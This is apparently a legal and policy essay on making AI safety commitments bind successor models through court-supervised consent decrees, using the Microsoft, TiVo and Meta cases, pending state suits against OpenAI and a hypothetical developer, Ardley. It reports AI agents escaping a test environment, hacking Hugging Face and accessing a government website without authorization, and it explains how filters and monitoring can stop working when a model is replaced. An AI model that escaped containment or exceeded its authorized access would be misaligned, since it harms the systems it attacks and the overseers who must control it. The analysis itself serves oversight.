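# Making AI safety commitments bind later models through court-supervised decrees

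## What a court decree is, and why replacing a model strains it

A consent decree is a settlement of a lawsuit that a judge adopts as the court's own order. The parties agree on the terms, and the court enforces them and can later change them. Governments and private plaintiffs in the United States have long used such decrees to reform prisons, police departments and dominant companies, and a few decrees now govern machine-learning systems. A decree could turn an AI developer's safety promise into a duty that a judge can enforce. But a decree usually runs for years, while AI developers replace their models every few months, and a protection built into one model does not automatically exist in the next. As of early December 2026, no frontier AI developer (a company that builds the most capable general-purpose models) appears to be under such a decree, so any account of one has to reason from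 other fields.

### A binding promise that one update broke

In a software case of this kind, the European Commission, which enforces EU competition law, fined Microsoft €561 million on 6 March 2013 for breaking a promise about web browsers. The Commission had suspected Microsoft of using the dominance of Windows to push its own browser, Internet Explorer. It closed that investigation in December 2009 without finding a violation, because Microsoft offered commitments, which the Commission made legally binding for five years. Microsoft had to show Europeans whose default browser was Internet Explorer a "choice screen" offering rival browsers. The screen worked well at first, and by November 2010 users had downloaded 84 million browsers through it.

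Then Microsoft released Service Pack 1, a bundle of updates to Windows 7, and PCs that came with the updated version never received the screen. The lapse ran from May 2011 to July 2012 and affected 15 million users, according to *Antitrust* (2013), the European Commission's press release on the fine. Microsoft (2012) reported roughly 28 million, but that was the number of PCs running the updated version. According to Microsoft, its update service used code called the "detection logic" to decide which PCs should get the choice screen, and the engineers who maintained that code did not realize that they had to revise it when the service pack came out. PCs with older versions still received the screen, so Microsoft estimated that about 90% of the PCs that should have had it did.

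Microsoft's *Commitments* (2009) extended the choice screen to every desktop version of Windows after Windows 7 from the day it went on sale, barred any circumvention, and obliged the company to send the Commission a detailed report each December. The failure was in the small piece of engineering meant to apply these terms to each new version, not in the wording of the promise.

The reporting duty also failed to catch the error. Microsoft's report of December 2011 wrongly stated that the screen was reaching every relevant PC. ITPro's *EU to revisit Microsoft browser case* (2012) reported that the Commission had taken the company's reports on trust. The Commission had appointed no independent trustee to check them. The competition commissioner, Joaquín Almunia, later conceded that this had been "naive", according to the law firm Jones Day's *Antitrust Alert* (2013). Rival companies noticed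 the missing screen and complained to the Commission, which passed the complaints on. Microsoft had a fix within one business day of finding the fault, but the breach had lasted fourteen months. Another law firm, Pinsent Masons, said regulators rely on companies' own reports because checking compliance is slow and expensive.

The fine was the Commission's first for breaking commitments of this type. It was about 1% of Microsoft's annual turnover, below the legal maximum of 10%, and the Commission had reduced it somewhat because Microsoft cooperated. Jones Day read the decision as treating an accidental breach as serious.

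A new AI model can arrive much as that service pack did, under a familiar product name and with nobody intending to remove anything. Any user or competitor can see whether a choice screen appears, however, but many AI safeguards work only to some degree, and outsiders may have no way of noticing that one has weakened.

### A contract that a judge enforces

Microsoft made its promise to a regulator, whereas an American consent decree involves a judge. In *Firefighters v. Cleveland* (1986), a case about a race-conscious settlement of an employment-discrimination suit, the U.S. Supreme Court described consent decrees as resembling both contracts and judgments. A decree is like a contract because the parties negotiate its terms and the court could not enter it without their agreement. It is like a judgment because the court enters it as one, can modify it even over a party's objection, and can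 punish disobedience as contempt. Defendants often sign before any trial and without admitting liability, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Consent Decree Fairness Act (S. 489/H.R. 1229)*.

Because a consent decree is partly a contract, it may contain broader relief than the court could have awarded after a trial. The U.S. Supreme Court requires the decree to resolve a real dispute within the court's jurisdiction, fall within the general scope of the case that the plaintiff pleaded, and further the aims of the law behind the complaint. The decree may not require anything unlawful. These rules suggest that an AI developer could agree to have every future model tested against a fixed standard, even where a judge might have hesitated to order it.

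Because a decree rests on agreement, it contains only what the parties bargained for. In *Firefighters* the justices repeated an earlier warning that a decree "cannot be said to have a purpose" of its own, since the parties' purposes generally conflict. A judge deciding whether a decree about one model also governs its replacement would therefore have little to go on beyond the decree's wording.

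The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer-protection agency, can settle a case by issuing its own order, which resembles a court decree but can be undone without a judge's approval. The company accepts the order without admitting liability. If it later violates the order, the agency has to sue, and a federal court sets the civil penalty (FTC, 2025). In December 2024 the FTC barred Rytr, which sells an AI writing assistant, from offering any service that generates customer reviews. A year later, under new leadership, it set the order aside with Rytr's agreement, having decided that its own complaint had never described a violation of the law (Bloomberg Law, *FTC Vacates Order Limiting AI Tool for Holding Back Innovation*, 22 December 2025). The FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order* also cited the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, which told the agency to review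 orders that "unduly burden AI innovation". The plan told it to review consent decrees and injunctions too, but to change those it would have to persuade a court.

Unlike all of these, a statute needs neither a lawsuit nor anyone's consent. It binds every company that fits its terms, and the legislature can amend it. A company writes its own voluntary pledge and can drop it, and the pledge itself creates no penalty if the company falls short.

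### How one model replaces another

A large AI model consists of a very long list of numbers, called weights, and an architecture, which specifies how a computer uses those numbers to turn an input into an output. Training adjusts the weights. Developers usually train a model first on a very large body of text and other data, which gives it general abilities, and then on a smaller set of examples and feedback, which shapes its conduct, including which requests it refuses. A successor model is any model that takes over the role of an earlier one, however the developer produced it.

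The smallest change is a fine-tuned update, in which the developer keeps the existing weights and trains them further on new material, perhaps to make the model better at programming. Retraining from scratch discards the old weights and starts again from random numbers, often with more data and computing power. In distillation, the developer trains a smaller, cheaper model to imitate the outputs of a larger one. A new architecture changes the model's design, so the old weights no longer fit. A company can also replace its own model with one licensed from another firm or one whose weights are public.

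In practice, firms combine these. A firm might train a large model from scratch, distill a small one from it for everyday use, and fine-tune the small one every few weeks, all under a single product name, and customers may see no sign of the changes.

### Where safeguards sit, and what happens to them

A safeguard is anything that keeps an AI system from causing a named harm. Whether a safeguard is inside the model or around it largely determines whether it stays in place when the model is replaced.

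Refusals that come from training exist only in a model's weights. A model retrained from scratch has none until the developer repeats the safety training, which may work better or worse than it did the first time. Fine-tuning usually preserves most of a model's earlier behavior, but it can weaken refusals even when the new training data has nothing to do with safety. A distilled model learns the larger model's caution only to the extent that its training examples show it, and examples that are mostly programming answers contain few refusals to imitate. A model bought from another firm has whatever behavior that firm trained into it, and the buyer may know little about how.

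Filters are separate programs, often small AI models, that check what users send and what the main model returns, and block some of it. They keep working after any replacement as long as engineers connect the new model to them, but they may become less accurate. Developers set a filter's threshold, the score at which it blocks something, by studying the old model's outputs. A successor that writes in a different style, or that produces images or long computer programs, may get past the filter or set it off constantly. Some filters examine the model's internal activity instead of its text. These depend on the model's particular weights, so a retrained model needs new filters.

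Suppose the old model gives a harmful answer to 1% of dangerous requests and the filter catches 95% of those answers. Then 5 harmful answers reach users for every 10,000 dangerous requests. If the new model refuses less reliably and gives harmful answers to 10% of such requests, the same filter lets through 50. If the filter also catches only 80% of the new model's harmful answers because their style is different, 200 get through, forty times the original number. An inspector who checked only whether both safeguards were present would still find them in place.

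Access rules determine who may use a model and for what. They include age checks, identity checks for sensitive work and limits on the number of requests. Rules attached to customer accounts carry over to a new model unchanged. Rules that depend on a list of model names do not apply to a new model until somebody adds it to the list, which is the same failure as with Windows. Companies also monitor use through logs, automatic alerts and staff who investigate them. The monitoring software carries over, but the baseline for normal use goes out of date. A model that works alone for hours produces activity that would have looked like abuse coming from a chatbot, so the alert thresholds need resetting.

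Company procedures, such as a safety review before release or a committee that can delay a launch, persist most easily when a model is replaced because they apply to the company. But they often start only when something triggers them, such as a test score that indicates a dangerous skill, and a trigger that suited one model can fail to work for the next.

If a developer publishes a successor's weights for anyone to download, the safeguards outside the weights stop protecting anything, because users can run the model without them. Safeguards can also differ between models that exist at the same time. In a pending suit, the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI protects its public models but omits or removes those protections in experimental ones.

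### The record of weaker promises

Most AI safety commitments so far have been voluntary. The best known date from 2023, when fifteen companies made eight commitments to the White House, including commitments to attack their own models to find weaknesses (red-teaming), protect model weights from theft and publish safety reports. Apple signed in 2024. Under the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments*, a commitment that mentions particular models applies only to those "overall more powerful than the current most advanced model" of the company concerned, which limits the successor models it covers.

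Read literally, that wording excludes most replacements, including a distilled model slightly weaker than the flagship and an update of equal strength. The version that the first seven companies signed in July 2023 set the threshold at the industry's frontier instead, so a company behind the leaders could have released a series of models without any of them being covered. Both wordings make sense if the worry is new and dangerous abilities, but they don't suit a safeguard, because a weaker successor can lose it as easily as a stronger one.

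It is hard to tell how far the companies kept these promises. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored all 16 signatories on what each had published by the end of 2024. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%. Eleven companies scored zero on protecting their model weights.

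These figures measure disclosure more than conduct. Apart from the commitment on public reporting, the companies had never promised to publish evidence, and a firm may have good reasons to keep secret how it protects its model weights. Some high marks mean little, since companies that make no audio or image models automatically satisfied the commitment on labeling such content. For indicators about a particular model, Wang and colleagues scored each company on its flagship, so the study cannot show whether safeguards lasted from one release to the next. The study's firmest finding is that nobody had set up a way to monitor the commitments.

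California went further with SB 53, in force since January 2026. It requires large developers to publish and follow their own safety framework, and it forbids misleading statements about compliance. The first dispute came within weeks. In February, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model and the first that the company had rated "high" risk for cybersecurity. OpenAI's framework calls for extra safeguards at that level to prevent a model from deceiving its overseers or sabotaging safety research. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released the model without those safeguards.

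*OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI called the framework's wording ambiguous. The company said the extra safeguards apply only when a model combines high cyber risk with the ability to work independently over long periods, an ability it believed this model lacked. It had given the same interpretation in the safety report it published with the model. It also acknowledged that it had no definitive test for such independence and relied on substitute measures. The Midas Project replied that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already led the world's benchmarks for autonomous work, and that the company should have resolved any ambiguity before the release. California's attorney general would not say whether the state was investigating.

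The sequence of events is awkward whoever is right about the framework. The company wrote the rule, a new model met one half of it, and the company explained what the other half meant in a document released with the model. Tyler Johnston, founder of The Midas Project, said SB 53 requires little more than "a voluntary safety plan of your choice" that is honestly reported and open to change.

In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had opposed, after its models escaped a test environment and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). In September, the Midas Project made a second allegation, that OpenAI had not published promised risk assessments for its newer Astra models (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). Federal policy has meanwhile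 continued to rely on self-regulation, and by October companies were starting to adopt a safety framework laid out by President Trump (Duball, *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*).

Under a consent decree, the developer could not rewrite the text alone, as it can with its own framework, and a judge would decide what the text meant for the new model. The parties could still disagree over wording, and a company with good lawyers could negotiate an ambiguous trigger into a decree as easily as it could write one into its framework.

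## Finding a case and a court that can make the promise binding

A judge can turn a promise into an order only after someone files a lawsuit alleging a violation of existing law, in a court with the power to hear it, even if the company and a regulator both want the order. The parties can settle without contesting the case. The Justice Department, for example, sued Meta over its housing advertisements in June 2022 and announced the settlement the same day. The complaint still matters because a decree has to stay within the general scope of what the plaintiff pleaded. A complaint only about a chatbot's advice to teenagers is a poor basis for a decree on how the company tests its next programming model.

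### Who can sue

The most likely plaintiff is a state attorney general. Every state has a law against deceptive business practices, and the attorney general can enforce it without having suffered any loss. For instance, the Florida Attorney General sued OpenAI under a statute that lets the office act "in the public interest". An attorney general can usually ask for an injunction, civil penalties and refunds for consumers.

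Some add a claim of public nuisance, which lets a government ask a court to end a condition that harms a whole community. The claim is useful because the court can order the defendant to remove the danger as well as stop creating it. In *People v. ConAgra* (2017), a California appeals court upheld an order that made paint companies pay to clear away lead paint, but only for homes built before 1951. Courts disagree about how far the doctrine goes. In 2021 Oklahoma's Supreme Court threw out a $465 million opioid judgment against Johnson & Johnson, refusing to extend nuisance law to the sale of lawful products. An AI developer would surely cite that decision.

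The FTC can sue in federal court for an injunction, and it can also issue its own orders, like the one against Rytr that it later withdrew. The Justice Department can sue under statutes such as the fair housing and antitrust laws. No federal statute makes an unsafe model unlawful in itself, so either agency would have to treat a safety failure as some other violation, most easily deception about how safe the product was.

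Private plaintiffs mostly want compensation, but some also ask for court orders. In Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), Michael Lines, a Californian who alleges that OpenAI's conduct nearly killed him, seeks damages and an injunction "to compel reasonable safeguards that protect other users". Federal courts limit such requests. Los Angeles police had choked Adolph Lyons unconscious during a traffic stop, but in *City of Los Angeles v. Lyons* (1983) the U.S. Supreme Court would not let him seek an order against chokeholds because he could not show that the police were likely to choke him again.

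Another plaintiff, identified only as Doe, has pleaded the sort of future danger that Lyons could not show. Doe alleges that ChatGPT fed a stalker's delusions before his arrest and will do so again once he is free and back online. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT* reported that Doe wants the court to stop OpenAI from providing therapy through ChatGPT and from producing psychological analyses that read like diagnoses. Such an order would govern what the product does, so it would also cover a new model released under the same name. But a private plaintiff can drop the request in return for a larger payment, and other users have no say.

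### The suits now pending

By mid-November 2026 at least eleven states were suing OpenAI. California's case comes closest to the problem of successor models. On 16 November its attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued in San Francisco Superior Court over the July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's escaped models. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), Bonta wants orders requiring OpenAI to stop the alleged unlawful practices and abate the nuisance. He also wants restitution, the surrender of profits, and $2,500 for each violation by each defendant.

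Bonta has sued two OpenAI entities and alleges more than 80 incidents in which the company lost control of its agents (AI systems that carry out tasks with little human direction). If a court counted each incident as one violation by each entity, the penalty would be about $400,000, a trivial sum for OpenAI. A court could find more violations, for instance by counting each person the company misled. Either way, the court's orders would probably matter more than the penalty.

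Those orders are broad requests, and a settlement or a judge would have to supply the detail. But Bonta, the California Attorney General, pleaded facts about OpenAI's whole way of developing models. He describes the models now in development as "drastically more advanced" than those on the market, and alleges that OpenAI broke its internal policies in testing them. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that he also cited OpenAI's own finding that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable. A decree about how OpenAI contains, tests and monitors its future models would therefore fit comfortably within this case. OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, answered that the state was singling the company out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified.

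Florida has asked for the most direct control over new models. Its attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued OpenAI in June over ChatGPT's safety and marketing. On 28 September he asked a state judge for a temporary injunction, which would last only until the court decided the case. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Faces Court Bid To Freeze ChatGPT Development* described the main request as a ban on developing new models "without independent third-party safety guardrails and approval". Uthmeier also wants the court to restrict minors' access to ChatGPT and stop OpenAI from advertising it as safe, accurate or reliable.

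An order like that would cover every successor, whether OpenAI retrained it, distilled it or designed it from scratch. But it fits the June suit poorly, because that suit was about a product that Floridians use, while a ban on development would reach work in California on models that nobody has released. The motion cites the Hugging Face attack and an agent's unauthorized access to an Australian health department's website to try to connect the two.

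Walker and Lotz (2026) noted in *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development* that OpenAI had recently announced a pause in training its most capable models until it had better safeguards. Uthmeier said that if OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, meant what he had said about slowing down, he could join the request to the court. If Altman had accepted, a voluntary pause would have become a court order. OpenAI replied that it wanted policies for the entire industry, "not just one company". The court does not appear to have ruled on the motion by early December.

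On 14 October eight more states (Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia) filed separate suits in their own courts. The states share outside lawyers, and their complaints have large identical passages, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026). The main charge is that OpenAI claimed its products were safe, especially for children, when they were not. The states also accuse the company of releasing one model after another with too little safety testing, which could support a decree requiring a test before each release. Iowa alone added a separate count about the testing of autonomous agents, which gives it a firmer basis than the other seven for terms on models still in the laboratory.

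Oregon sued OpenAI in Multnomah County on 17 November for $2.035 billion, accusing it of endangering children and lying to parents, according to the state's announcement (Duncan, 2026, *AG Rayfield Launches “Keeping Kids Safe” Initiative, Takes Action Against OpenAI*). A decree on those claims could plausibly govern how every later version of ChatGPT treats minors, but adding terms about agents that attack other companies' computers would be a stretch.

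Only one of these cases reaches several developers at once. On 12 November the consumer group Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco, seeking to block further development of the most advanced models, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). The nonprofits rely on California's unfair competition law, as Bonta does, but since 2004 private parties suing under that law have had to show that they lost money or property, a requirement Bonta does not face. The nonprofits can argue that they meet it, because in 2023 the state's Supreme Court accepted that an organization can do so by spending staff time to counter the practice it objects to, but they will first have to convince the court that this applies to them.

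The most notable ruling so far sent Florida's case against OpenAI back to state court in September, according to Dickerson's *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court* (2026). OpenAI had moved the case to federal court, arguing that it raised a federal question because the state referred to the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA), a federal law on data about children under 13. Florida replied that it was suing only under Florida law, according to WQCS's *OpenAI lawsuit lands in Fort Pierce federal court before Judge Aileen Cannon* (2026).

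If the other states also stay in their own courts, eleven judges could issue different orders about the same model. A developer that wanted to settle would prefer a single text, like the master agreement through which the big tobacco companies settled with 46 states in 1998. Each state then had its own court enter a consent decree to enforce that agreement.

### What a judge may approve

Under the Cleveland firefighters' case, an agreed decree can go further than an order after trial, but a judge still has to approve it. Federal courts in California ask whether the deal is "fair, reasonable and equitable" and whether it breaks the law or offends public policy. They look at how the parties reached the deal and what it contains, and they presume a decree is valid if lawyers negotiated it at arm's length.

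That test comes from a case that also shows parties can agree to terms a court could not order after trial. The Sierra Club, an environmental group, had sued a manufacturer, Electronic Controls Design, over water pollution, and the company agreed to pay environmental organizations. The federal government objected that a Clean Water Act penalty had to go to the Treasury, and the trial judge refused to enter the settlement. The appeals court reversed that decision in 1990. A penalty imposed after trial would have gone to the government, but the company was free to agree to other terms. State courts apply their own versions of the test. In California, a judge may reject an agreed judgment that is contrary to public policy or rests on a mistaken rule of law.

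By consenting, an AI developer also gives up defenses that could defeat an order after a trial. Without a consent decree, it would probably argue that its models' output is speech and that requiring approval before release is a prior restraint, which American courts rarely allow. The law here is unsettled. In May 2025, at an early stage of a suit over a teenager's death, a federal judge in Florida declined to treat a chatbot's output as protected speech.

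A company can give up this defense by agreement. In 2018 Elon Musk settled a securities case on terms that came to require a Tesla lawyer to approve some of his posts in advance. He later argued that this violated his free speech rights. In 2023 a federal appeals court rejected that argument because people who sign consent decrees can waive such rights. A judge would have had great difficulty imposing the same rule on Musk without his consent.

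Under the rule of preemption, federal law displaces conflicting state law. The federal government has declined to enact AI guardrails of its own, as Walker and Lotz pointed out, so a state court's order has less federal law to conflict with. A developer that settles can normally waive a preemption defense too. But if Congress later prohibited something the decree required, the waiver would not help, since a decree may not require anything unlawful.

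A court's approval of a settlement does little unless the court also keeps the power to enforce it, as *Kokkonen v. Guardian Life* (1994) shows. An insurance agent and his company settled their dispute in front of a federal judge, who then dismissed the case in an order that did not mention the settlement. When the two sides later disagreed about the terms, the judge ordered the agent to comply, but the U.S. Supreme Court held unanimously that the judge no longer had the power to do so. A federal court can enforce a settlement after dismissal only if its order includes the terms or expressly retains jurisdiction over them. Otherwise the injured party has to file a new suit for breach of contract, usually in state court. California's courts follow a similar rule and keep the power if the parties ask them to.

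This clause is essential in a decree about successor models. If a developer's lawyers negotiate a strong testing duty but the court dismisses the case with a bare order, the duty will be only a contract when the next model comes out.

### How Meta came to consent

In the most recent large example, Meta and 29 states asked a federal judge in California on 26 August 2026 to enter a consent judgment about teenage users of Facebook and Instagram. The states had sued in October 2023, alleging that Meta misled the public about the dangers of its platforms and collected data on children under 13 in violation of COPPA. Meta maintained that all its conduct was reasonable and lawful, and it did not have to concede otherwise to settle.

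The settlement took nearly three years to reach. The *Joint Motion to Enter Consent Judgment* (2026) describes more than two years of talks between Meta and the states, involving lawyers and technical experts, that continued until a trial had begun. Meta agreed to default daily limits and nighttime blocks for teenagers, stronger age checks, new tools for parents, and payments to the states. In return, the states released their claims.

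The motion also shows how little argument a judge may hear once both sides agree. The parties explained why the deal was fair in two paragraphs, and most of the fourteen pages are lawyers' signatures. Nobody in the case had a reason to point out a gap in the wording. In a decree about AI models, such a gap might not be noticed until the company had replaced the model everyone had in mind.

The judgment incorporates the settlement agreement, as *Kokkonen* requires, so the court can enforce all of the agreement's terms. The judgment lasts ten years, long enough for a developer that replaced its main model every four months to go through thirty models. Meta also waived challenges to the judgment, which should keep it from reviving the free-speech arguments that social-media companies regularly make against state laws on teenage users.

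Some of Meta's obligations become stricter only if its competitors accept equivalent ones. The clause addresses a fear that any company in a competitive market will have, in this case that teenagers who reach a limit on Instagram will move to an app without one. It makes consent easier to obtain, but it also makes part of the protection depend on companies that are not parties to the case.

A similar clause might appeal to OpenAI, which has publicly told both Florida and California that rules should apply to the whole industry. There is a case for delaying a time limit until rivals adopt one too, because users may leave an app that is alone in imposing it. A duty to keep dangerous models contained during testing adds expense and delay for the developer but does not drive customers away, and the public needs it whatever rivals do. A plaintiff could reasonably insist that such duties bind from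 the first day.

Seven of the eleven states now suing OpenAI also signed the Meta settlement: Arizona, California, Idaho, Kansas, Nebraska, Oregon and West Virginia. Their lawyers can use that settlement as a template. But Meta agreed to it only after a trial had begun, and the suits against OpenAI are a few months old at most.

### Promises that no court entered

OpenAI already has safety obligations to two states, but no judge ordered them. In 2025 the company wanted to restructure as a for-profit public benefit corporation, still controlled by its nonprofit parent, and it needed the attorneys general of California and Delaware not to object. Both have power over charities, and Delaware's attorney general legally represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, in OpenAI's case all of humanity. They bargained for commitments and let the plan go ahead in late October.

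The most relevant commitment concerns the Safety and Security Committee of the nonprofit's board. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) lets the committee require safety measures, "up to and including halting the release of models or AI systems", even when the company's own risk thresholds would allow the release. Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists the same power. On questions of safety and security, directors must consider only the nonprofit's mission, not shareholders' profits.

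This is a rather good way to cover successor models, because the committee's authority extends to any model and nobody has to update a list when a new one appears. But OpenAI promised only that the committee will have the power to stop a release, not that the committee would use it, and OpenAI accepted no measured standard that a model must meet. It could therefore release a model with weaker safeguards than the last one without breaking its promise.

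CalMatters' *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025) reported critics' doubts, and the first year has supported some of them. Not For Private Gain's *Update* (2026), a review by a group that opposed the restructuring, found that the committee had formally delayed two models. The delays became known when the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman over OpenAI's turn from its nonprofit mission toward profit. The group could not establish whether anyone had told the committee about the escapes that led up to the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI had also promised that within a year a second director would serve only on the nonprofit's board, but after ten months it had not named one.

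If OpenAI broke one of these commitments under a consent decree, the attorney general could ask the judge who had entered the decree to hold the company in contempt. Under the memorandum, he would have to file a new suit in San Francisco Superior Court, which both sides accepted as the place to settle disputes. He would have to prove that the commitment was a binding promise and that OpenAI had broken it, and then persuade the judge to order OpenAI to keep it. OpenAI would risk contempt only if it disobeyed that order. The suit might not end until after OpenAI had retired the model involved.

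California Attorney General Bonta sued OpenAI in November, thirteen months after his office signed the memorandum. He sued under the state's unfair competition and nuisance laws, so he has to prove his case from the beginning. OpenAI had agreed in the memorandum to regular meetings and "timely information about its operations". Bonta now alleges that the company answered subpoenas about the loss-of-control incidents with a small amount of public material and redacted messages. A decree could have given the state a right to records of those incidents, with a judge already in place to enforce it.

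The memorandum has one advantage over most decrees. It has no expiry date and ends only if both sides agree in writing, whereas a court can change or end a decree over one side's objection. But no judge would have to approve the ending, so a future attorney general who lost interest could release OpenAI from all of it by written agreement.

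## Defining which models and which companies are covered

A judge can enforce a decree only for the models and companies it covers. The parties define that coverage when they know only the current model, but the court may have to apply their definition years later to a system with a new name, new weights and perhaps a new maker. The parties can write the definition in several ways, each of which handles some of these changes better than others.

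An imaginary developer makes them easier to compare. Ardley sells a chat assistant called Wren, which 40 million people use each month, 3 million of them under 18. The current model, Wren 4, took 2 × 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train (10²⁶ is a 1 followed by 26 zeros). After a state sued, Ardley signed a consent decree promising that Wren would not give minors instructions for harming themselves. It keeps the promise by training the model to refuse such requests and by running a filter over the model's answers. Now Ardley wants to replace Wren 4, and it has six options:

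1. Fine-tuning: Ardley updates Wren 4 to improve its programming.
2. Retraining: Ardley trains a new model of the same design from scratch, using 5 × 10²⁶ operations.
3. Distillation: Ardley makes a small model from Wren 4, using 10²⁵ operations.
4. New architecture: Ardley designs a more efficient kind of model and trains it from scratch with 8 × 10²⁵ operations.
5. Bought-in model: Ardley licenses a model from another firm and runs it under the Wren name.
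6. A system of several models: Ardley's software passes each question to one of five models, one of which specializes in health.

### Named products "and successors"

The simplest method is to name the product and add the words "and successors". Nobody has to measure anything, and it is clear which product the parties mean when they sign. The difficulty comes later, if a court has to decide what counts as a successor. This has happened to Microsoft twice in the United States.

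The Justice Department sued Microsoft in 1994 over the terms on which it licensed its software to computer makers, and the court entered an agreed decree in August 1995. The decree covered the versions of MS-DOS and Windows then on sale, the forthcoming Windows 95, and successor versions or products that Microsoft marketed as replacements. It excluded Windows NT, a separate line for business computers, and NT's successors. In 2001 Microsoft replaced both lines with Windows XP, which it had built on NT. XP was therefore both a replacement for a covered product and a successor to an excluded one. By then the two sides were fighting a much larger case, and no court had to decide whether the 1995 decree covered XP.

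An earlier dispute arose over a different clause of the decree, which barred Microsoft from making a computer maker license another product in order to get Windows. The clause still allowed Microsoft to keep "developing integrated products", a phrase the parties never defined. From July 1995 Microsoft supplied its browser, Internet Explorer, with Windows 95, and its licenses forbade computer makers to remove it. In 1997 the Justice Department asked the court to hold Microsoft in contempt, with damages of $1 million a day, and to ban such licenses for every version of the browser. The department argued in its brief that Internet Explorer was a separate product, and that permission to develop integrated products did not allow Microsoft to force one on computer makers.

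The trial judge found the clause too ambiguous for contempt. In December 1997 he nevertheless issued a temporary order covering Windows 95, Internet Explorer 3.0 and 4.0, and their successor versions. The D.C. Circuit reversed that order in *United States of America v. Microsoft Corporation* (1998), partly because Microsoft had not received proper notice. The appeals court also thought the judge had misread the proviso. In its view, an integrated product combines functions in a way that gives the buyer some advantage over buying them separately and combining them at home. Microsoft only had to make a plausible claim of such an advantage, because judges are poorly placed to second-guess software design. Bolting two programs together would not be enough, and neither would rigging Windows to crash if someone deleted the browser.

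Microsoft (1998) welcomed the ruling and quoted the court's provisional view that Windows 95 with Internet Explorer was "a genuine integration". Judge Patricia Wald, who dissented in part, would have weighed the benefits of combining the two against the evidence that customers regarded them as separate products. Her approach would have given the government a better chance, but it would have required a judge to study each new version of Windows.

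An AI decree could fail in the same way. Suppose Ardley's decree covers Wren but exempts "features of other products", which sounds harmless while Wren is a separate app. Two years later, Ardley builds Wren into its email program and retires the app. Ardley could easily name an advantage of combining the two, and the same 3 million minors would be using a product the decree didn't cover.

The Justice Department and Microsoft settled the larger case with a second decree, which the court entered in November 2002. This time the definition of Windows covered the products on sale, their successors, and two unreleased versions listed by their code names, "Longhorn" and "Blackcomb". The decree therefore already covered Longhorn when Microsoft released it to the public as Windows Vista more than four years later.

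The U.S. Department of Justice's *Third Revised Proposed Final Judgment* also tied several of Microsoft's duties to its release schedule. For example, Microsoft had to let users and computer makers hide its own add-on programs, and for each new version of Windows this duty covered the programs that existed seven months before the last test version. The parties did not have to return to court for each release.

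The same definition let Microsoft decide "in its sole discretion" which software code made up Windows. Without some limit, Microsoft could have escaped its duties about browsers by declaring the browser part of Windows. The decree therefore defined add-on programs by what they did, so a browser or an email program counted even if it was part of Windows. But a new kind of program counted only if Microsoft had also distributed it separately, it resembled a rival's product and it had a trademark. In 2007 Google complained that the desktop search built into Vista met the definition. Microsoft disputed this but agreed to change Vista in its first service pack, and the parties left the legal question open.

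A decree can identify the models it covers by code name when the company already knows what it will release. The Windows decree needed only two code names for most of a decade, but a developer that replaces its main model every four months would use up two within the first year.

### When a redesign counts as the same thing

If a decree leaves "successor" undefined, a judge might look to patent law, where courts often have to decide whether a redesigned product falls under an old order. The leading case is *TiVo v. EchoStar* (2011). A jury had found that EchoStar's digital video recorders infringed a TiVo patent, and the judge ordered EchoStar to stop selling the infringing recorders and any others "not more than colorably different" from them, and to disable the recording function in most of the infringing recorders already in customers' homes. Fifteen EchoStar engineers spent about 8,000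 hours over a year rewriting the software, and the company then sent the new version to the recorders. The trial judge held EchoStar in contempt of both parts of the order.

The federal appeals court for patents used the case to set a new test. A judge should compare the feature of the old product that led to the finding of infringement with the same feature of the new one. If the difference is significant, the patent owner has to bring a new case. If it is not, the judge asks whether the new product still infringes, and may find contempt if it does. The company's effort and good intentions do not excuse a violation.

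The appeals court told the trial judge to reconsider the ban on sales under this test, but it upheld the contempt finding on the order to disable. EchoStar had changed how the recorders worked, but they were still recording. EchoStar argued that the order applied only to recorders that still infringed, but the court said EchoStar should have raised this objection years earlier by appealing the order. The companies settled within weeks for $500 million.

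The test for whether a retrained model counts as new concerns the feature that caused the trouble. If a court had found that Wren 4 gave minors instructions for self-harm, and the retrained model gave them too, it would hardly matter that every weight was different, or that Ardley's lawyers could truthfully call the retraining a larger redesign than EchoStar's. A retrained model that refused at first but gave the instructions later in long conversations would be a harder case, and the two sides would probably call experts to argue over how much had changed.

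Because Ardley admitted nothing in the consent decree, there is no earlier finding to compare a later model with. The parties can instead describe the forbidden conduct in the decree. The surviving part of the *TiVo* order is a good example. It named the machines and the function that EchoStar had to turn off, so the judge did not have to compare old software with new.

### Descent from a covered model

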